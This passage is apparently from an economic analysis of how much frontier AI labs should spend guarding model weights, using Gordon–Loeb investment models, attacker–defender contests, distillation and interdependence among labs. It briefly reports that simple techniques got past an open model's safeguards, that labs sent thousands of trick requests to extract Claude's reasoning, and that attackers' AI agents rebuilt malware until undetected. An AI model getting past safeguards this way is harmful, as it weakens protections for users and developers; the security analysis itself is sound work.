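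Assuming that each new model is worth the same as the last is also cautious for a growing company. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, slightly below Rijo's figure, and its growth over three months at 45%. If each six-monthly release were worth just 39% more than the model it replaced, growth would offset depreciation, and the average value at risk would equal the previous model's value at release.

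The average could also be misleading because a thief may strike when the weights are worth more than average. The most valuable weights may belong to a model that the lab has finished training but not yet released.

How fast a model loses value also depends partly on the lab's own security. Stout reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had built an open-weight model, Kimi K3, by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation helps open models catch up, a lab that stops it slows the depreciation of its own models, which makes their weights more worth protecting.

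### Whether the harm to others fades too

A stolen model loses commercial value when a better model appears, but it remains just as able to help somebody attack a hospital. The external loss from a theft shrinks if defenders fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit, or if somebody publishes an equally dangerous model, so that the thief gains little by stealing.

Cyberattack capability gives some idea of how long that takes. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Five months after announcing it, Anthropic found similarly strong abilities in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model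 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other measurements broadly agree with this account. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put open models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months.

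A theft of Mythos Preview in its first week could therefore have deprived defenders of most of their five-month head start. The same theft in October would have added much less to the danger from cyberattacks. This may not hold for biological weapons, where open models may lag by a different amount, or for theft by a rival army that wants the model for itself.

The next table shows how much this matters in the illustrative example. The lab replaces its model every six months, and the private loss averages $7.2 billion throughout.

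| What happens to the external loss (illustrative) | Average external loss per theft | Society's optimal spending |
|---|---|---|
| It does not fall | $90 billion | $1,294 million |
| It disappears after five months, when an equally dangerous model becomes free | $75 billion | $1,182 million |
| It falls as fast as the commercial value | $65 billion | $1,101 million |
| An equally dangerous model is free from the start | $0 | $280 million |

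In the first three rows, society's optimum is still around four times the lab's own optimum of $280 million or more. The gap closes only in the last row, and only because the harm there can happen without a theft. A lab whose models trail the best freely downloadable ones can reasonably treat weight security as a private business matter, but a frontier lab cannot, because each of its new models starts out with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

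Once an equivalent model is freely available, stealing the lab's model adds no further harm. People can still use the free model to hurt others, and no spending by the lab will stop them.

### Security that outlasts a model

Some security measures, such as a review of the software that serves a particular model, protect only that model and lose their purpose when the lab retires it. Others, such as guarded buildings, tamper-resistant hardware and vetted staff, protect every model the lab trains for as long as the measures remain in place.

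Fast depreciation is a better reason to buy security that will also protect later models than to buy less security. A measure that cut the illustrative lab's chance of theft from 20% to 10% a year would save about $360 million over one model's six months. If it protected ten models in a row, it would save $3.6 billion over five years, before discounting.

Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, extended the Gordon–Loeb model to security that lasts. In their version, the protection depends on a stock of security assets, K, instead of on one year's spending. Holding the stock has two yearly costs: the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, *r*, and the share of the assets that wears out or becomes obsolete. Krutilla and colleagues write δ for this share, but *w* avoids confusion with the falling value of the model. The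 company should add to the stock until the last dollar of assets saves *r* + *w* dollars of expected loss a year. With a class I function, the optimal stock is

K* = [(αβvL / (r + w))^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If *r* + *w* equals 1, this is the original Gordon–Loeb formula, so the one-period model can be read as assuming that all of a company's security purchases are worthless after a year.

Suppose the first $100 million of the illustrative lab's security spending still halves the risk, but now buys assets that lose 20% of their value a year, and the lab could earn 10% on the money elsewhere. If a theft would cause it a private loss of $10 billion, the lab should hold $716 million of assets, which cost it about $215 million a year and reduce its chance of theft to 2.4%. If its security instead expired every year, it would spend $347 million a year and still face a 4.5% chance.

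The 37% limit still applies to the yearly cost of the assets, but their value can reach 0.37/(*r* + *w*) of the yearly expected loss. For the illustrative lab, that is 123%, or about $2.5 billion, so a lab that spends more than a year's expected loss on a secure building is not necessarily overspending.

How long security investments keep their value is uncertain. Krutilla and colleagues assume that they lose between 10% and 33% of it a year, mainly because large organisations replace their computer equipment every three to five years and smaller ones may wait up to ten. They call these figures illustrative, and note that security software becomes obsolete as threats change. A wall probably keeps its value for longer than a program that detects the attack methods of 2026. A developer can also lose the benefit of vetting staff if they leave for a competitor.

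### What a month of delay costs

Security can also slow a lab down. If fewer people are allowed to handle the weights, fewer can help when an experiment fails, and a review before each release can delay the launch.

A lab with Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion earns $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, delaying its release by a month would lose the lab about $0.56 billion, more than the illustrative lab's yearly security budget.

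Lost revenue is more than lost profit, because serving customers costs money. At the 11% adjusted operating margin Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic, the lost profit would be about $60 million. The true figure is probably higher, because the lab has already paid to train the model by the time it is ready to release.

The cost could be much larger if the lab never made up the lost time. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month, so staying one month behind that path would reduce the lab's revenue by nearly $2 billion per quarter. This is a pessimistic case, because a single late release would rarely hold back everything else the lab does.

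Fast depreciation weakens the case for protecting old models, but it also makes delaying new ones more expensive. If competitors' progress halves a model's value every six months, a model released a month late has already lost 11% of its value.

Delay fits easily into the Gordon–Loeb model. If every dollar of security spending also causes *c* dollars of delay, the company's total cost becomes

(1 + c)·z + S(z, v)·L

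For a class I function with β = 1, the optimum is

z* = [√(αvL / (1 + c)) − 1] / α

With a fixed loss of $10 billion and a *c* of 1, the illustrative lab's optimal spending falls from $347 million to $216 million, and the remaining chance of theft rises from 4.5% to 6.3%. If the lab also accounts for depreciation, its optimal spending falls further to $169 million. Delay has a larger effect than depreciation in this example, but nobody has published a good estimate of *c*.

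Society should count delay differently from the lab. When a lab releases a model late, some of its lost sales go to competitors, so society loses less than the lab does. If half of the delay cost is such a transfer, society's optimal security spending is $1,055 million, compared with $900 million if all of it is a real loss. But a delay can also hold back benefits the lab would never have been paid for, such as faster medical research, and these would lower society's optimum.

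### Whether strong security would cripple research

Brundage agrees with the pessimists that lost time is the main drawback of strong security. In 2025, when Brundage was writing, no lab was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and a measure that slowed a company by half would be untenable. At half speed, a lab with a three-month lead would lose it in six months, and even a 10% slowdown would use it up in two and a half years.

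Some traditional security methods might do still more damage. Many essential researchers at American labs are not US citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone would force them out. Keeping teams from discussing their work with each other would leave fewer people to solve each problem. Pessimists conclude that a lab could lose its lead through the measures meant to protect it.

Brundage proposes that labs protect fewer things, but protect them well. Almost nobody needs a copy of the weights, including most researchers, who can send requests to a system that runs the model. The lab can lock the files inside a data centre and control the data going in and out, while staff keep using the model. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already guard secret keys worth billions of dollars in a similar way, and people rely on those keys whenever they shop online.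 Brundage would give less protection to most algorithmic secrets, which are harder to contain.

This seems right for people who only need a model's answers. It is less clear for engineers who make the model run faster and researchers who study its internal calculations, because they need much more direct access to the weights. A lab could build special tools for them, but the tools would take time to write and might not support every experiment. The disagreement is largely about how many such people there are and how much the stricter system would slow them down. A lab could estimate the slowdown by moving one research team to that system and comparing its progress with that of similar teams.

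Brundage's plan would also leave the lab's methods exposed to theft. Much of the lab's lead over competitors depends on those methods, so the plan probably does more to prevent misuse of a particular model than to keep a rival state from catching up.

### When waiting pays

The calculations so far assume that a lab must decide now. If it can wait, it may learn something that changes the decision. Economists call the right to postpone an investment a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which lets its owner buy a share later at a fixed price. Waiting is valuable when the investment is hard to reverse and the future is uncertain.

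Technology is one source of uncertainty. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard, 2021) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to several periods and finds that an expected technological shift can lower the optimal level of spending. For a lab, the shift might be an improvement in confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted even while processing it. Brundage did not think this was ready for full-sized models in 2025, but considered it a priority for investment.

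Suppose the illustrative lab could spend $1 billion on a secure data hall that would cut its remaining yearly chance of theft from 4.5% to 0.5% for five years and reduce its expected private loss by $400 million a year. But there is a 50% chance that new chips will make the hall redundant after the first year. The next table ignores interest and counts the same five years in both rows.

| Decision (illustrative) | Expected net benefit to the lab | Expected net benefit to society |
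|---|---|---|
| Build now | $200 million | $11.0 billion |
| Wait a year, then build only if still needed | $300 million | $7.5 billion |

The hall is worth building now, but the lab does better by waiting, because waiting avoids a 50% chance of wasting most of the money. Building it at once is better for society, because the hall would reduce expected total loss by $4 billion in the first year alone, far more than the lab could save by waiting. An externality can therefore make a lab act too late as well as spend too little.

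Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that a company can rationally hold back part of its security budget until a breach shows where it needs the money. That makes sense when breaches are frequent, visible and survivable. A lab may never detect a theft of its weights, so it could wait for years without learning anything. Gordon, Loeb and their co-authors later suggested, in a paper reprinted in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), that companies would postpone less spending if they shared information about threats.

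Theft is also irreversible, so a lab that waits too long risks a permanent loss, while one that builds too early wastes money. Krutilla and colleagues recommend including both uncertainty and irreversible damage in the analysis, and mention leasing as a way to avoid owning equipment that soon becomes outdated. A lab could similarly rent a secure site for two years while it waits for better chips.

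Some measures also require a lab to stop work while it installs them. Chronopoulos et al. (2017), in *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, model a company that must suspend operations to install a security patch. They find that the option to invest is worth more when a patch is more likely to become available. A lab may lose the least time by moving to a more secure system between two training runs.

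Buildings and vetted staff take much longer to put in place than a patch. If a secure site takes two years to build and a lab releases a new model every nine weeks, the site will open about eleven models later. A lab that waits to build until it has a model attackers would pay any price to steal will have to protect that model with whatever it started building at least two years earlier.

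## Attackers who respond to the defence

Any attacker would pay only so much for a model, so a lab with a strong enough defence can make theft cost more than it is worth. The calculations so far do not account for this. They treat theft like flooding, in which a given level of protection leaves a given probability of disaster. Cordes (2011), in *An Overview of the Economics of Cybersecurity and Cybersecurity Policy*, points out that attackers, unlike nature, react to defensive measures.

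An adaptive attacker observes or anticipates the defence and chooses effort, method and target accordingly. Improving a lab's security reduces the risk of theft by less than the Gordon–Loeb model suggests if thieves respond by trying harder, and by more if they give up.

### What a stolen model is worth to a state

An attacker's willingness to pay is the most it would spend on a theft that was certain to succeed. For a criminal gang, this depends on what it could earn with the model or sell it for. For a state, it depends on how much better off it would be with the stolen model than with its best alternative, such as training its own model or waiting for a free one.

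A state that steals a model saves the full cost of a training run only if it would otherwise have trained an equally good model at once. Waiting makes training cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that kept up with the methods and waited 16 months would need only a quarter as much computing.

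The time saved may be worth more than the money saved, but only if the state has enough chips to use the model. A chip shortage makes having the model early less valuable because the state can run fewer copies, but it also makes skipping a training run more valuable because the run would be harder to carry out.

Suppose a theft would save a state six months and the $2 billion cost of a training run. Each month saved would be worth $2 billion if the state had enough chips to run the model as widely as it wanted. If it had only two-thirds of those chips, the six months would be worth $8 billion, and it would pay up to $10 billion for the theft. With one-third of the chips, it would pay up to $6 billion.

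The value of a month is a guess, and a government that expected a war might set it far higher. State budgets give some evidence of what attackers can afford. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and cites an alleged $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. SL5 should stop single operations with budgets of up to about $1 billion. A state might pay more than these amounts for a model it considered decisive.

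### A contest between one lab and one attacker

Suppose that the lab first spends *z* on defence. The attacker sees this and then spends *a*, and the theft succeeds with probability

a / (a + z)

Economists call a game in which one side commits itself first and the other responds a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied companies that set their output in this order. If *a* never changed, this would be a class I function with β = 1. Here the attacker chooses *a* to maximise its expected gain,

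V·a / (a + z) − a

where V is the prize, meaning the attacker's willingness to pay. The attacker keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected gain. That happens when V·z/(a + z)² = 1, so its best reply is

a* = √(V·z) − z

and the chance of theft is

1 − √(z/V)

Once *z* reaches V, the attacker's best reply is to spend nothing. Above this deterrence threshold, an attack costs more than it is worth.

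The defender anticipates this reply and minimises z + L·(1 − √(z/V)), where L is its loss from a theft. The solution is

z* = L² / (4V)

if L is below 2V. Otherwise the defender spends V and the attacker stays away.

| Illustrative contest for a $10 billion prize | Defence | Attack | Chance of theft | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, counting its private loss of $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 50% | $7.5 billion |
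| Society, counting the total loss of $100 billion | $10 billion | $0 | 0% | $10 billion |

Reducing the chance of theft from 100% to 90% costs $100 million. The next four ten-point reductions cost $300 million, $500 million, $700 million and $900 million, and the sixth costs $1.1 billion. Each reduction is worth $1 billion to the lab, so the lab stops after the fifth. Each is worth $10 billion to society, so society would buy all ten. Society's total cost, including security spending and expected losses from theft, would be $52.5 billion under the lab's choice instead of $10 billion.

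As the lab spends more on security, the attacker also spends more until the lab's spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value, and then spends less. The chance of theft falls throughout. A security team might therefore see attacks intensify after its budget goes up and wrongly conclude that the extra spending had no effect.

This is a one-shot game with a single prize, and theft is certain without any defence. The $2.5 billion covers the whole contest, so it isn't comparable with the $347 million a year in the earlier example, which starts from a 20% yearly chance of theft.

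In this contest, the best budget can also exceed the Gordon–Loeb bound of 37% of the expected loss. When L is 2V, the defender spends V, which is half of the expected loss. For a $10 billion prize, the best budget exceeds the bound whenever the loss is between about $14.7 billion and $27.2 billion. The bound fails for the same reason as in Willemson's counterexample. Once spending passes a quarter of the prize, each further dollar removes a growing proportion of the remaining risk, so the risk is not a log-convex function of spending.

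### Two published models of deterrence

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, let the attacker choose how many times to try. They adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment that dates from around 1951 at RAND. The defender moves first and lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from *v* to *s*. The attacker sees *s* and makes *y* attempts, each costing *c*, for a prize of *G*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

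1 − (1 − s)^y

The attacker gives up if *s* is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to *c*/*G* when the cost of an attempt, *c*, is small compared with the value of the prize, *G*. At this threshold, the average cost of achieving one success is about equal to the value of the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower *s* to the threshold the "price of deterrence".

Depending on the starting vulnerability, the defender should spend enough to deter attacks, spend less and accept some attacks, or spend nothing. The best budget can jump between these options. In one example, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to the attacker, who pays $3,500 per attempt. Deterrence then requires a success rate of at most 4.9% per attempt. If the starting vulnerability is 50%, the formulas give a best budget of about $73,000, compared with about $12,500 in the Gordon–Loeb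 model. At a starting vulnerability of about 65%, deterrence costs roughly $95,000, as much as the defender would expect to lose by doing nothing. Above that level the best budget drops to zero, until the starting vulnerability passes about 92% and a modest budget becomes worthwhile.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful for a frontier lab. A failed attempt can alert the lab's security team, which makes the next one harder, but the attacker can also learn from the failure.

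Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study flaws in AI systems that are already in use instead of stolen weights. An attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw. The attacker finds it first with probability ra/(ra + m), where *a* is the attacker's effort, *r* is how much each unit of effort achieves, and *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws. This is the same ratio as in the illustrative contest. An attacker who wins the race gains *v* per unit of time until the defender repairs the damage, which happens at rate μ. If a unit of effort costs *c*, the attacker stays away once

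m·μ ≥ v·r / c

The defender can therefore deter attacks by finding flaws sooner, by repairing damage faster, or by doing some of each.

Majumdar and Chavan find that deterrence is not always worth its cost. In their example, which uses illustrative values, the attacker succeeds half the time if the defender buys nothing extra, and compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. If a unit of discovery costs 1.5 and a unit of repair costs 2, the defender buys a little of both, and the attacker still succeeds a third of the time. Full deterrence is the best choice only if a unit of discovery costs no more than 1 or a unit of repair costs no more than 0.25.

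Repairing the damage after a breach does little to protect a lab's weights, because it cannot undo the copying. A quick response helps only while the copying is still going on. A cap on outgoing bandwidth is therefore useful, because it slows the copying and gives the lab more time to respond. The economic model fits stolen access better, such as the contractors' unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, because the lab can cut off that access.

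### Spending that keeps attackers away

*Productivity Space of Information Security*, Kanta Matsuura's extension of the Gordon–Loeb model, distinguishes measures that make attacks fail from measures that prevent attacks from happening at all. In the version that Kanai and Matsuura set out, the chance of a breach is the vulnerability *v* multiplied by the chance of an attack, *t*, and spending lowers both:

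v^(αz + 1) · t^(βz + 1)

Here α measures how well spending reduces vulnerability, and β measures how well it reduces the chance of an attack. If both are low, a company should spend nothing. If only α is high, it should concentrate on assets of medium vulnerability, as under class II. If β is high enough, even very vulnerable assets are worth protecting, because the spending discourages attacks.

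In the yearly example, the illustrative lab spent $379 million under a class II function and was left with a 1.4% chance of theft. If each $100 million spent also cut the chance of an attack by a quarter, the lab would spend only $303 million and the remaining chance would fall to 1.0%. But the attackers in Matsuura's model have no goals of their own and their number falls according to a formula, so the model cannot represent attackers trying harder or changing their method.

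Kanai and Matsuura distinguish attackers who start and then run into obstacles from attackers who never start because a public security rating deters them.

Visibility matters in the illustrative contest too, because the attacker gives up only if it can see the defence. If each side had to choose its spending without seeing the other's, society would spend $8.3 billion and the attacker $0.8 billion, and the theft would succeed one time in 11. Society's total cost would be $17.4 billion instead of $10 billion.

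This is an argument for letting outsiders check a lab's security and publish the result. Publishing the details could help a thief, but a lab could disclose how secure it is overall without revealing how it protects itself. It might also be tempted to overstate its security. Ebel and Mitra suggest that each side could gain by spreading false estimates of what is at stake, and a lab could likewise gain from false claims about its defences, at least until somebody tests them.

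### Copying through answers

An attacker who finds the weights too expensive to steal may get something almost as good through distillation, which means training another model on the target model's outputs. The clearest evidence of large-scale distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued in September. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international brand of Zhipu) have collected billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it makes building a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

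The agencies date DeepSeek's collection of training data to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so their details need some care. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports their general picture, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The report attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026.

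These companies adapt quickly. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and shifted its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Another lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign with the tricks that had worked. A model that treats attempts as independent leaves out this kind of learning.

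The agencies recommend that US developers watch for suspicious patterns of use and share what they find with each other. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected accounts receive. This makes the copied data worth less, which lowers the prize in the contest instead of raising the cost of winning it.

Distillation also affects how hard a state will try to steal the weights. Suppose the illustrative state could gain $6 billion of the $10 billion prize by distilling the model from its answers, at a cost of $0.5 billion. Stealing the weights would then be worth $4.5 billion more to the state than distillation. If a theft would still cost the lab $10 billion, the lab would do best to spend $4.5 billion on security, which would deter the attack. If all distillation were blocked, stealing the weights would again be worth $10 billion to the state, and the lab would return to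 spending $2.5 billion and losing the model half the time.

Labs should still try to stop distillation, because it also loses them customers. But a lab that succeeds should expect more attempts to steal its weights, and should budget for both defences together.

### Insiders and other ways in

A thief can also switch methods and keep the same target. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and concludes that strong security against one category does not protect a lab from the others. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

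Specialists worry most consistently about insiders. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about several advanced techniques but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on the theft of research methods, participants rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

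Suppose the illustrative attacker can either break into the network or recruit an employee, and money spent guarding one route does not protect the other. The attacker will choose the less protected route, so the lab should protect both equally. Deterring the attacker now costs $20 billion, or $10 billion for each route. Because each dollar now buys less protection, the lab's own best budget falls from $2.5 billion to $1.25 billion in total, and the lab loses the model 75% of the time instead of 50%.

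Measures that protect several routes at once are therefore especially valuable. Keeping fewer copies of the weights leaves fewer places to break into and fewer people to bribe. RAND describes keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend dividing up research methods so that few people know all of them. At the highest levels, they expect this to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights does.

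### When AI makes attacks cheaper

Anthropic writes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals. In the cases it investigated, a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal group used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

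AI can also weaken a standard defence against malicious software. Security companies usually learn to recognise the software, which forces the attacker to write something new. A Russian espionage operation had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools. When a product recognised a tool, the agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that this shifts the cost back onto defenders.

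None of this evidence measures how much cheaper it has become to steal a frontier model. Anthropic's cases come from people who misused Claude, and most of their victims were probably easier targets than a leading lab. The next table therefore shows several possible reductions in the cost of attacking. Halving that cost doubles what each of the attacker's dollars buys, which has the same effect on the defender as doubling the prize.

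| Cost of attacking (illustrative) | Lab's best budget | Chance of theft | Society's best budget | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $2.5 billion | 50% | $10 billion | 0% |
| Half | $1.25 billion | 75% | $20 billion | 0% |
| One-fifth | $0.5 billion | 90% | $50 billion | 0% |
| One-tenth | $0.25 billion | 95% | $25 billion | 50% |

As attacks get cheaper, the lab spends less on protection because it gets less value for its money. Society at first wants to spend more, so the gap between what the lab spends and what society wants grows. Society also stops paying for full deterrence, but only once attacks cost less than a fifth of what they did originally.

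Cordes reaches a similar conclusion with a supply-and-demand diagram. Cheaper attacks increase both the benefit and the cost of defending. If the two effects roughly cancel out, security declines unless defenders spend more than their own interests justify.

In Majumdar and Chavan's example, when attacks cost an eighth of the usual amount, the defender stops paying for extra discovery and buys only faster repair. The average time under compromise is then more than 60% shorter than for a defender who can improve only discovery. Faster repair is a sensible way to limit damage when prevention is too expensive, but it does not help a lab once its weights have been stolen.

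AI also helps defenders, including those who had early access to Mythos Preview. If AI made attack and defence cheaper by the same factor, neither the chance of theft nor either side's spending would change in the contest. The effect of AI therefore depends on which side gains more, and Anthropic's cases cover only the attackers.

### Whether partial defence against a state is wasted

SL3 is not meant to stop governments, so one might conclude that a lab should either pay for full protection against states or not bother, since anything in between would only delay a successful attack.

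In the illustrative contest, the first $100 million of defence saves the lab $1 billion in expected loss, even though the attacker values the model at $10 billion and responds as well as it can. But that result depends on the assumption that every extra dollar of defence lowers the chance of theft.

Suppose instead that whoever spends more always wins. The attacker would then beat any defence below $10 billion by spending slightly more, and a lab that had spent $9 billion would lose its model just like one that had spent nothing. The objection is correct here, at least if there is only one attacker and the lab knows exactly how much that attacker would pay.

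Real labs face many possible attackers with different budgets. RAND describes its categories of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, so a lab that falls short of SL5 may still be too expensive a target for most attackers. If a defence cost $1 billion to beat, an attack would cost more than North Korea allegedly spends on all its cyber operations, but not more than the United States spends. Even the most advanced states rarely carry out operations at the top of the scale, so a lab that only such an operation could breach will probably face fewer attacks.

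A limit on the attacker's budget also helps the lab. If the illustrative state would spend no more than $1 billion on a single operation, the lab's best budget would be about $2.2 billion, and the chance of theft would be 32% instead of 50%.

Analysts often estimate how secure a system is by what it would cost to break into it. RAND cautions against relying too much on these estimates, because a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can reuse them for much less. A defence that would cost a newcomer $1 billion to beat might cost an experienced intelligence service a fraction of that, though each use of the service's best tools risks exposing them.

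Partial defence can also delay a theft. If a model loses half its commercial value in six months, a six-month delay halves what a commercial rival gains from stealing it.

Full deterrence is also risky because the attacker's willingness to pay is uncertain. If society spends $10 billion to deter a state that would pay $40 billion, the theft still succeeds half the time, and the mistake costs $20 billion. If it spends $40 billion to deter a state that would pay only $10 billion, the mistake costs $30 billion. Overestimating is the more expensive error here, whereas underestimating was the more expensive error for the size of the external loss. Some attackers may not weigh costs and benefits at all, and no amount of spending will deter them.

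Partial defence is therefore usually worth something, and a lab acting in its own interest will choose it. In the contest, full deterrence would leave the illustrative lab $2.5 billion worse off than its own best budget would, but would spare everyone else $45 billion of expected loss. Unless somebody else contributes, the lab has good reason to choose only partial defence.

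## When one developer's security depends on another's

Several labs have models of roughly the same quality, so a thief who finds one lab too well defended can try another. The danger from theft therefore depends on how careful all of these labs are, and no single lab controls it. Economists call this interdependent security.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways a group's protection can depend on what its members contribute. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer security and illustrates them with a city wall. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest link case, the wall is uneven and attackers climb over at its lowest point. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

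| Case | Who sets the level of protection | Example among AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The lab that gains most per dollar, while the others free-ride | Checking software that every lab uses |
| Weakest link | The lab that gains least per dollar | Guarding models of nearly equal quality |
| Best shot | The lab that gains most per dollar | Designing secure hardware that others can copy |

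When labs have nearly equal models, a thief targets whichever lab is easiest to rob. In Varian's weakest-link case, a lab gains nothing by being more careful than the least careful lab, so it matches that lab's effort, up to the level it would choose if security depended on its effort alone. Any common level of effort, including none, is stable as long as no lab would choose less on its own.

If the labs are identical, the highest stable level of security is also the one they would choose jointly. Every lab has to pay to raise the minimum level of security, but every lab also benefits, so each faces the same trade-off as the group. However, this result counts only the labs' own losses and leaves out the illustrative $90 billion that would fall on others. When the labs' costs differ, the lab with the highest costs sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a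 lab with very high costs.

### Why precautions reinforce each other

Real thieves don't always find the easiest target, so it is more realistic to give each lab its own chance of theft. If three labs face independent chances p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that thieves succeed at one or more of them is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

A small cut in p₁ lowers this by (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) times the size of the cut. This factor is 0.25 if the other two labs each face a 50% risk, and 0.90 if they each face a 5% risk. A lab's precautions prevent the loss of a near-equal model only when thieves also fail at the other labs, so the precautions are worth more when the other labs are careful too.

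The next table applies this to the illustrative lab, on the assumption that the first theft causes the whole $90 billion external loss and that later thefts of equally good models add nothing to it.

| Chance of theft at each of two rivals (illustrative) | Effect of a small cut at this lab | Society's best spending at this lab |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | $706 million |
| 20% | 0.64 | $1,063 million |
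| 5% | 0.90 | $1,251 million |
| 0% | 1.00 | $1,314 million |

Careless rivals weaken the case for a lab to spend on guarding its weights, but they don't make that spending pointless. Even with two rivals at 50%, the socially optimal amount is about twice the $347 million that the lab would choose for itself.

The risk of a theft also grows with the number of labs. If three such labs each spent $347 million, each would face a 4.5% yearly chance of theft, but the chance that at least one of them had its model stolen would be about 13%.

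### Two labs that wait for each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airlines to study this problem. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing the bomb had come from Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

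In their model, a firm, such as an airline, can buy protection at cost *c*. This reduces the probability that the firm causes its own loss, *L*, from *p* to zero. An unprotected partner can still cause the firm the same loss with probability *q*.

Suppose two labs have equally good models, and a theft from either costs each of them $10 billion because the thief can then undercut both. Each lab can spend $4 billion on protection, which reduces the chance that its model is stolen from 50% to zero.

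| Expected cost (illustrative) | Lab B invests | Lab B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A invests | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion | A: $9 billion, B: $5 billion |
| Lab A does not invest | A: $5 billion, B: $9 billion | A: $7.5 billion, B: $7.5 billion |

If only A invests, it pays $4 billion and still has a 50% chance of losing $10 billion to a theft from B. If neither invests, the chance of at least one theft is 75%, so each has an expected loss of $7.5 billion.

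When B invests, A does better by investing too, at $4 billion instead of $5 billion. When B does not, A does better by saving its money, at $7.5 billion instead of $9 billion. Both investing and neither investing are therefore stable, since neither lab would gain by changing its mind alone. In general, there are two stable outcomes when

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

which here means a cost between $2.5 billion and $5 billion.

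Here each lab would pay for protection if it could count on its rival to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The two labs can waste $7 billion between them only because neither trusts the other to invest.

Protection is worth less to a lab when it has more unprotected rivals. With three labs, it is worth only $1.25 billion to a lab whose two rivals have none, because it helps only if thieves fail at both of them. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, by contrast, a dangerous bag can reach only one other airline, and the danger from others falls as the number of airlines grows. A stolen model can hurt every competitor at once, which is closer to their example of a computer network. There, an intruder who reaches one machine can easily reach the rest, and the incentive to protect one's own machine approaches zero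 as the number of unprotected machines grows.

### Tipping

Sometimes a few firms can move a whole industry from no one investing in protection to everyone investing. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, following the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose there are three labs and protection costs each of them $2 billion. It is worth $1.25 billion to a lab with two unprotected rivals, $2.5 billion to a lab with one, and $5 billion to a lab with none. If no lab has invested, none wants to go first. But once one does, the second lab gains by investing, and then so does the third. By then the first lab's protection is also worth more than it cost.

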